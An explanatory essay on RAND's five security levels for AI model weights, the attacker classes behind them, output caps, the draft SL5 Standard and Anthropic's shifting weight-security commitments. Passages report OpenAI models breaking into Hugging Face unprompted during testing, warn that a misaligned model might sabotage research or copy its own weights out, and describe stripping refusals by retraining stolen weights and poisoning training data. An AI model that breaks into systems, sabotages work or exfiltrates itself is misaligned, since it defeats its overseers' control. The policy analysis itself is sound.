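# RAND's security levels for AI model weights as a commitment that binds before release

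## What the five security levels require

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, proposes five levels of protection against the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. SL1, the lowest level, should stop an amateur, and SL5 should stop the most heavily funded operations of the most capable states. The report was written for company security teams and the officials who have to talk to them. AI companies and their critics have since used the levels to say how well a developer must guard a model, in some cases from the time of training.

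### Why the weights

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) in a text. It converts the text to numbers, then multiplies and adds them in a fixed arrangement called its architecture. The weights are the constants in that calculation. Training adjusts them over enormous amounts of text until the predictions are good, and they are then stored in files. In 2024, RAND put the size of those files in the terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time of its development.

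RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding staff and research. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief who takes the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it.

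Someone who steals a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that monitoring a company's public interface no longer matters once someone runs the model independently, and that a little further training can remove the refusals a developer has trained in. People learned that refusals could be removed this way from Meta's Llama model, which leaked in 2023. A model from the French company Mistral leaked the following year. Nevo did not consider either leak much of a security failure, since Meta gave Llama to almost anyone who asked and Mistral had shared its model with clients. Neither leak is evidence of what a determined thief could do to a company that tries hard to protect its weights.

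RAND studied weights rather than code or data because the weights hold everything expensive about a model in one place and because a company has a fair chance of guarding them. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers have to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the company never had exclusive control of it. A weight file of several terabytes is much harder to move unnoticed, and most people who work with it never need to read it in full.

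That choice leaves a gap, since a company at SL4 for its weights may still be losing its methods through conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) address this in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which considers the threat the same five attackers pose to the know-how behind models. They write that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method helps only thieves with the computing power and talent to apply it. For those thieves, though, the method can improve every model they build. The report defines a separate set of levels for such know-how and relabels the 2024 scale WSL1 to WSL5.

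### From attackers to levels

The team began by interviewing 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31): six from government national security, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. An insider is someone who already has legitimate access, typically an employee.

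With their help RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", by people, time and money:

- **OC1** is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- **OC2** is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- **OC3** is ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million and substantial attack infrastructure. Insiders also belong here, despite having far fewer resources.
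- **OC4** is about 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and state resources such as legal cover and access to communications networks.
- **OC5** is about 1,000 people with years to spend, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

The OC classes rank operations, not the organisations that run them. A leading intelligence agency can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a few priorities.

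RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting outdated software. Others exploit zero-days, software flaws not yet known to the vendor or the wider security community. The list also covers bribery, wiretaps, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret.

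The experts then helped to score every vector for every class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance that a single operation succeeds, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, for more than 80 per cent. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. "Success" means a real step towards the weights, which may fall well short of a complete theft. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1-like defences, so they are not estimates of an attacker's chances against a company that has reached SL3 or SL4.

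One rule ties the scores to the levels. A security measure enters at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on the vector that the measure blocks. Five of the 38 vectors show it at work:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Countermeasures enter at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
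| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from power use, timing or noise) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

RAND adjusted the rule's results over several rounds with the experts, so some measures appear at a different level than the rule alone would give. For example, the independent layers of defence meant to withstand an occasional zero-day first appear at SL3.

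The cut-off is somewhat questionable because an attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would have about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the overall chance, and an attacker who can mount a hundred operations a year could easily make ten attempts.

Some attack vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND counts eight of these, although its published scores yield nine: deliberate backdoors in security products, model extraction (reconstructing the weights from a model's answers), side-channel attacks, evasion of physical access controls, penetration of hardened hardware, armed break-in, military takeover, planting a spy as a job candidate, and using leverage over the organisation. Six of the nine depend on people or on physical access. A company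 that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered most of the nine.

### The levels and their benchmarks

RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop and gives it a benchmark, a list of the measures RAND estimates are the minimum for stopping that attacker. Each benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo put the total at 167 measures.

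| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Log of access to the weights; multifactor login; yearly internal security review |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists, in moderate-effort or untargeted attacks (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys for login; penetration test by an accredited outside firm |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that hinder copying; caps on the number of people with access; insider-threat programme; two independent security layers |
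| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state institutions (OC4) | Physically separate storage; output limits in hardware; ban on phones and laptops near the machines; four independent security layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that of Top Secret material; eight independent security layers |

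RAND defines SL5 more tentatively than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker or most of that attacker's operations, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attacker's operations.

RAND designed the benchmarks with five settings in mind: training, research on trained models, internal deployment (the company's own use of a model), access through a public interface, and installation on another organisation's machines. The first three can all come before release, the point at which outside users get access, and none of the levels depends on a model having customers.

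The lower levels mostly require diligence. SL1 allows two weeks for routine software updates on company devices. Personal devices must have security updates within seven days at SL2, and critical ones within two days at SL3. Most of what SL2 requires would be familiar to a well-run technology company, but it must be done everywhere, because one forgotten copy of the weights on a weak server would defeat the protections elsewhere.

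At SL3, authorised staff may no longer read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They must use an interface that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, run their own code on a secure server that limits how much output leaves it, or work in an isolated room that no data leaves. The benchmark caps access at 100 people for output-limited work, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, meet none of these conditions.

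Output limits slow the theft of model weights, and the cap on the number of accounts matters as much as the quota for each one. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher gets 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need about 83 years to steal a 1-terabyte model this way, and all fifty together would need 20 months. But models still work reasonably well at reduced numerical precision, so a thief doesn't need the full file, and RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need a little over eight years, and all fifty would need two months.

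SL4 extends output limits to every connection and enforces them in hardware, for instance with cables of limited bandwidth, rather than trusting software at the critical points. The total data leaving in a year must stay below a small share of the weights' size (RAND suggests 5 per cent and asks for more research). SL4 also calls for confidential computing where available, in which a protected chip holds the only key to the encrypted weights and runs only approved code, so that even the people operating the machine never see the weights unencrypted. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4's storage requirements. SL5 cuts the weights off from the outside world except for production use, and allows hardware and software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source.

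RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed completely. If an attacker had a 30 per cent chance of breaking any one layer, and the failures were unrelated, two layers would both fail 9 per cent of the time, four would all fail less than 1 per cent of the time, and eight less than one time in ten thousand. But a state with fifty zero-days may well have one for each layer. This is why RAND doubles the number of layers at each level, and why it requires testers to attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole.

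The most important boundary for someone reading a company's promise is between SL3 and SL4. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers both insiders and criminal syndicates. Nevo explains that SL3 groups them because both start from behind the first line of defence, the syndicate through its zero-days and the employee through a staff login, so many of the same measures work against both at a similar cost. Protection against states begins at SL4. An employee with a grudge falls under SL3, but one whom an intelligence service has recruited and equipped is part of a state operation, which SL3 is not meant to stop.

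### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They argued about the details of SL3, such as whether it should be slightly stricter or looser. They disagreed about the basic problem at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Nevo discussed a similar pair of extremes with Rodriguez and Harris. He considered the view that standard industry practice stops even the best state operations "pretty clearly disqualified by the evidence", and the opposite view slightly overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. The range between these views is wide. Nevo and colleagues also note that most advanced state attacks never become public, so the record of detected attacks understates what such attackers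 can do. The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks rely more on informed guesses than the lower ones do.

Experts disagreed more sharply about how many people should be allowed access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. In 2024, according to Nevo, hundreds of people had access even at the companies that took security most seriously. To show the risk, he imagined 50 employees, each of whom the chief executive trusts with 98 per cent confidence not to steal the weights. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds.

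The 2 per cent is an assumption, and a pessimistic one if it means that one employee in fifty will actually commit a serious crime. But the risk still rises steeply with headcount under a more optimistic assumption. At 99.5 per cent confidence in each employee, it is about 22 per cent across 50 people and about 78 per cent across 300. RAND addresses this by distinguishing kinds of access. A researcher who can query the model but cannot copy it adds much less risk, so SL3 pairs its caps with restricted interfaces.

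Experts also split over output limits, which some thought extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, and others thought both ineffective and harmful. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to a company's productivity and culture. They overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

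### What a level does and does not settle

In 2024, RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that carrying out all its measures would probably require help from the national security community. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The benchmark avoids anything that depends on novel research, but RAND thought that developing and installing the missing pieces might take around five years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is one attempt to specify that work.

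Meeting the benchmarks for a level also doesn't guarantee that level of security. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it expects companies to substitute equivalent measures where their circumstances differ. A company that consistently falls short of the SL3 benchmarks probably lacks SL3 security, but one that meets them all may still be vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one path to the weights. For example, strong defenses against hackers don't stop a bribed technician.

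The scale estimates how much protection a set of measures is likely to provide, not which level a particular model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly present their own levels in the same way, as roughly what it would take if an organisation wanted to secure something against a given attacker. Whether a model warrants SL3 or SL5 depends on what it can do, whether those abilities threaten national security, and whether others can get comparable abilities elsewhere. Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding a copy of them no longer has any value.

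## Why weight security is asked for before release

A model can be worth stealing long before the public can use it. Its weights exist as files from the first copy that a training run saves, and the developer may then use the model privately for months. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that Anthropic began using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. A security commitment that took effect only at public release would not have applied during those four months.

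### The argument from theft

The developer's filters, monitoring and refusal training do not stop a thief who runs the weights elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) says that anyone who has the weights might be able to undo the model's refusals, even if no one could trick the model into complying through the public interface.

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has argued for acting early. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, its policy director, Painter (2025), gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer needs assurance that the model will refuse such requests through its intended interface and that nobody can take the weights. Under an if-then commitment, a developer that can't yet provide these safeguards stops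 advancing its models' capabilities until it can.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) comes closest to stating the full argument. It argues that testing a model just before release does little to prevent theft, because the weights can be stolen earlier. Theft is also harder to stop than other risks. A company can end the risks from public or internal use by ending that use, but halting a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights already made can still be stolen. Deleting them helps only if nobody has copied them first. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they build more powerful models, as laboratories must do with dangerous pathogens.

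Weight security must be in place earlier than most safeguards against misuse. A filter for public requests isn't needed until release, but the weights must be protected by the time training produces a dangerous model. The developer therefore has to anticipate the danger, because a test on the finished model comes too late to protect the weights during training. METR suggests testing earlier and forecasting what the next model will be able to do. RAND mentions the blunter option of applying strong measures by default to any potentially risky model that nobody has yet assessed.

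The structure of company frameworks can be read as making weight security the *main* duty before release, though none of these writers calls it that. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) best supports this reading. If a model crosses one of Google's misuse thresholds, adequate weight security is a condition of developing it further, while safeguards against misuse are a condition only of external deployment. But for models that could automate AI research, Google also requires safeguards on high-risk internal use, so even in this framework security is not the only duty before release.

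### When a model can speed up AI research

The argument so far concerns what a thief might do with the weights. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, adds a worry about what the developer will do. If others can immediately steal an AI that greatly accelerates AI research, the developer cannot give safety much priority without risking being overtaken.

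Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and wants to spend three of those months on testing. Its lead lets it do so without falling behind. But if a rival with enough computing power gets the weights on the day training ends, the lead is gone, and each month of testing puts the developer a month behind.

Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of 2025 because the danger he had in mind was criminals stealing weights and publishing them. He wants SL5 for AI that greatly accelerates research. He doesn't say why SL4 would fall short, but the likely reason is that such a model would be a top-priority target for the most capable states, and only SL5 is aimed at operations of that kind. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is likewise meant mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research, where a model's value comes increasingly from internal work rather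 than from customers. Such a company might have little reason to release its best model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also treats strong autonomous research ability as a "natural deadline" for security measures, since stolen models could improve themselves.

I̶t is an uncomfortable conclusion, because SL5 would itself use up some of the lead it protects.

Stein-Perlman accepts this. He thinks a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would be rushing ahead. If SL5 proves too burdensome, he thinks the company should keep clearly better security than its rivals, prepare to prove it, say openly that the rush is making everyone less secure, and try to coordinate. The timing is also tight. The *SL5 Standard* aims to make SL5 achievable for companies by 2028 or 2029, and its draft cites OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,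 as expecting automated researchers by 2028.

### Harm that needs no theft

A model can do damage before release without its weights leaving the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). METR had warned the year before that, even before release, employees might misuse a powerful model in secret, and a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, possibly while still in training.

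Weight security covers these dangers unevenly. The measures that stop a thief from copying weights should also hinder a model that tries to copy itself. The *SL5 Standard* treats such a model as a kind of insider threat, though its first draft has no measures specific to it. An employee with permission to use the model could have it write a plan for a cyberattack. The plan might fill only a few pages, so a limit designed to stop terabytes of data from leaving would not catch it. A limit on data volume probably would not prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face either, though a complete disconnection from outside networks would.

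*Beware delaying public deployment* takes the objection further, arguing that a safety check at public release comes too late if the company has already handed its research to a misaligned AI, because that AI shapes its successors. The author tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, the author would even prefer that the company release them publicly before using them in its own research.

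This is a good reason to doubt that release is the right moment for most checks, but it does not weaken the case for weight security. A company can offer a model to the public through an interface and still guard the weights. According to a footnote in the essay itself, some models may be too dangerous to train at all, partly because someone might steal them. Weight security is one of several duties before release, and a company that has met it may still be running a dangerous model on its own machines.

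### What rivals can get without the weights

A rival may not need the weights. One alternative is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival can collect enough outputs as an ordinary customer. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists distillation among the disadvantages of releasing a model, because it shortens the leading developer's lead.

Distillation is a weaker argument against weight security before release than after it. Outsiders cannot query a private model, so to distil it they would first have to break in or recruit an insider. An intruder could also try to distil the model into a smaller one on the company's own machines and steal that instead. According to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many processors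 for some time.

Stolen know-how is a more serious problem, since it can leak at any stage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop with 20 experts and found 44 ways to steal it. Most come from the 2024 list for weights. The six new ones are:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- learning from former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside them
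- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The experts rated several of the 44 routes as feasible even for amateurs, among them exposed passwords and former employees.

The knowledge at risk is very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The report mainly recommends dividing up this knowledge so that no single employee holds all of it. At the lower levels, companies would share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the higher levels, they would use separate encrypted systems and eventually separate staff.

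How much this weakens the argument depends on the thief. A terrorist group is unlikely to have the computing power and talent to use a stolen method, so the weights matter more to it. A rival state may have both, so Stein-Perlman's argument is weakened more than the argument from misuse. Even perfect weight security would not preserve a developer's lead if its methods were leaking. But it would be hard to protect the methods while leaving the weights exposed, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as the foundation for protecting know-how.

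Keeping a model's weights secret also has less value if anyone can download another model with the same dangerous ability, because stealing the private one then adds little danger. Google allows for this by accepting a level of security that matches what other developers apply to similar models. Painter reports that after the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models appeared, companies began asking what their commitments should require once comparable systems are widely available.

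Secrecy protects a private model's lead over the best open model. That lead is usually largest when training has just finished, and it shrinks as others catch up. If open models take a year to match a private one, strong security that starts six months after training misses half the period in which it could help. Open models are therefore a reason to relax protection as a model ages, but they make early protection more important for a model that is well ahead. A thief who publishes the weights can also end the lead at once.

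### What strict security costs

Security takes people and time away from research. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is larger, and SL4 for about 100 people. Painter points out that some companies have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the requirements might mean halting research and moving the whole team of 30 onto security.

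The experts consulted on know-how generally agreed that strong security measures were both needed and expensive, whether they stressed the need or the expense. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the expense for a particular organisation.

These costs are a good reason to match the security level to the danger, but not to wait for release, because secure buildings, vetted staff and suitable chips can take years to arrange. Painter has also seen written commitments lead companies to hire for security earlier than they otherwise would, because managers realise that a lack of security could delay the next model.

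### A worked example of an outgoing-data cap

How much security interferes with ordinary work depends partly on how much data has to leave the machines that hold the weights. The illustrative figures below assume that the weights fill 2 terabytes and that a thief controls the entire outgoing connection. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a useful copy may be a tenth of that size.

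| Cap on outgoing data | Time to remove 2 TB | Time to remove 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per second | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 4 MB per second | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 2 days |
| 10 kB per second | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |

A public service limits how low the cap on outgoing data can be set. Serving a million tokens per second, at four bytes each, takes 4 MB per second, and an attacker could use a connection that size to steal the whole model in under six days. Before release there are no customers to serve, so the cap can be much lower. A connection limited to 10 kB per second still carries 2,500 tokens per second, roughly what 400 people could read at once. AI agents working on research produce far more text than that, but most of it can stay inside the data centre. Redwood Research suggests keeping a model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts there,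 and placing the researchers' own servers next to the data centre.

Redwood Research also describes a way to reduce the traffic after release. The AI company trains a weaker model, whose theft it could accept, to imitate the strong one, and keeps copies on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts most of each answer, so only corrections to its predictions have to cross. In a small experiment with open models, the corrections took less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, a million tokens per second would need 125 kB per second, and sending out 2 terabytes at that rate would take about six months.

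The author, who claims no expertise in security, estimated about a 25 per cent chance that the cap would force thieves to break in physically at low cost to the defender, and a 60 per cent chance that it would be a useful line of defence. Even a perfect cap would not stop intruders who control the machines from using the model where it is.

A company's cap on outgoing data also means little unless the company gives the size of its model. For SL5, RAND allows no more than 50 GB a month to leave a completely isolated network by any route, with several people reviewing each transfer. For a 2-terabyte model, that comes to 30 per cent of the weights in a year, well above the 5 per cent that RAND suggests for network connections at SL4. The fixed allowance drops below 5 per cent only when the weights exceed 12 terabytes.

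### Training inside a weight enclave

The *SL5 Standard*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026, shows how such limits would affect training. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies. The draft focuses on measures that companies must plan years ahead, with the aim of letting a company put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

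The draft puts all work on protected models on a network with no outside connections. Any work that touches the weights directly, including training, running the model and studying its internals, happens in a "weight enclave" within that network. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, so researchers can't write and try out code interactively, as many of them normally do. They can experiment more freely elsewhere on the network, and the protected model may also write and run experiments there, but without direct access to the weights.

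Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Enclaves must not have direct network links to one another, so any data that exceeds this limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The rest of the protected network can span several cities over encrypted lines.

This is a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites. The sites normally have to keep exchanging updates, which can be about as large as the weights themselves, so a link fast enough to carry the updates is also fast enough to steal the weights. For one type of training, the drafters suggest carrying updates between sites once a day on physical media, but they call this speculative and say that training across sites may prove infeasible. They leave open whether any long-distance connection could be made secure enough against a state, and invite evidence that might change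 the rule. Under the current draft, a company that can fit its training run into one facility can keep its usual arrangement of machines, but a company that needs several facilities would have to redesign the run or give up SL5 for that model.

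## What company frameworks promise, and when it applies

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven more companies that have adopted something similar. Companies revise these documents often, so a promise made one year may be gone the next. Five questions help in judging what a framework promises about weight security:

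1. Which security level or attacker does it name? Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise of "strong security".
2. Which capability threshold triggers it? If nobody can measure the threshold, the company decides for itself when its duty begins.
3. Does it bind in training, in internal deployment or only at release? A thief can take the weights at any of these stages.
4. Is it a commitment, a goal or a recommendation to others? One document may contain all three.
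5. What must the company do if it falls short? Some frameworks give no answer.

Anthropic is a good example because it has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and, in 2026, greatly changed what it promises and when those promises apply.

### Anthropic's commitment in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not correspond to those of RAND's SLs.

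The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

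A footnote limited Anthropic's promise of robust controls against "employees" to insiders with no access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, counted as a "sophisticated" insider and was out of scope. RAND's SL3 has no such exception, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still lack SL3's protection against the employees best placed to steal a model.

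Anthropic added this exclusion in May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons risk that concerned the company would arise only if many people had an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals) was more likely than theft to cause this, and few employees were capable of theft. That reasoning is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because one insider could then give everybody the unguarded model.

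ASL-3 mostly specified results and let Anthropic choose the controls. The company had to analyse the threats, follow industry security frameworks, arrange audits and attacks by outside testers, and show that partners' machines met the same criteria. It expected security and related work to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its staff. It named the RAND report as guidance to follow "where appropriate" but did not adopt a RAND level. In October 2024, Anthropic also published a non-binding list of planned controls, including approval by more than one person for access to weights, research tools that give no direct access to them, and fake weight files to trap intruders.

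The standard applied to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If tests could not show that a model was far enough below one of these thresholds, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states, but Anthropic never defined ASL-4 in detail.

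The commitment applied during training. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the company had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as an isolated network. If it could not, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. Another footnote allowed training to continue once ASL-3 security was in place, even if the safeguards against misuse were not ready.

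The pause depended on a comparison with a model that Anthropic had already found to need ASL-3. Anthropic had to do a full assessment only after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of other improvements, so a new model might cross a threshold some time before anyone fully assessed it.

Anthropic's promise also had an exception, so it was conditional even in 2025, though many readers took it as absolute. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was passing the same threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate.

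### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, keeps that division.

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Versions 3.0 and 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Level or attacker | ASL-3, against most non-state attackers; later ASL-4, against states | ASL-3 protections for Anthropic; "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the industry |
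| Trigger | Weapons help for novices, or an automated entry-level researcher; for ASL-4, dramatic acceleration of AI | For ASL-3, chemical or biological weapons help; for SL4, novel weapons of these kinds or automated research |
| Stage | Training, storage and deployment | ASL-3 protections continue for relevant models; a duty to delay development depends on rivals |
| Kind | Commitment with an escape clause | Commitment to keep ASL-3 protections; public goals for improvement; SL4 as a recommendation |
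| If it falls short | Interim measures, deletion of weights, or a pause in training | Report the gap; delay only in certain competitive situations |

The SL4 recommendation has the same wording in both 2026 versions. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations as a whole that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommended level could also change, because Anthropic ties it to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

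For models that can automate research, the recommendation is that a developer should be able to argue that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most capable states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommended level, SL4, falls short of that aim because it is not meant to stop the top-priority state operations that such a model would probably attract. Stein-Perlman asks for SL5 instead.

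Most of the relevant changes between February and July concern the trigger. In version 3.0, a model crossed the automated-research threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and further acceleration likely. The doubling is a demanding test because, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

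### Why Anthropic changed it

The main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge but this was not strong evidence that the danger was high. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to put the higher-level safeguards in place alone. On this last point, Anthropic quoted RAND's statement that SL5 was "currently not possible".

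The quotation is accurate but supports less than it seems to, because RAND was writing about SL5 in 2024, while Anthropic moved SL4 into its recommendations. RAND's requirements for SL4 are difficult and expensive to meet, but RAND did not call that level impossible. Anthropic's argument about competition is stronger, and it would hold even if SL4 were expensive but possible.

Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A second promise applies if competitors do have such models and all of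 those competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match those measures, again delaying if necessary.

Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Both also depend on knowing what competitors have built in private, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

### What critics said

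Williams and Freund, who published their analysis through the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world because it was costly, but a report admitting high risk while justifying deployment would not get the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting that came with them.

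They became more positive on a closer reading because Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, they had doubted that it would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. Their most useful observation is that the starting point has changed. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals did not follow. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same result, but under the new one inaction leaves security where it is.

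Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, concluding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about model releases remained, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. This fairly describes who decides, but the chief executive and another company officer also made the final judgement under version 2.2. The difference is that version 3 no longer includes the list of consequences.

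### The threshold is met

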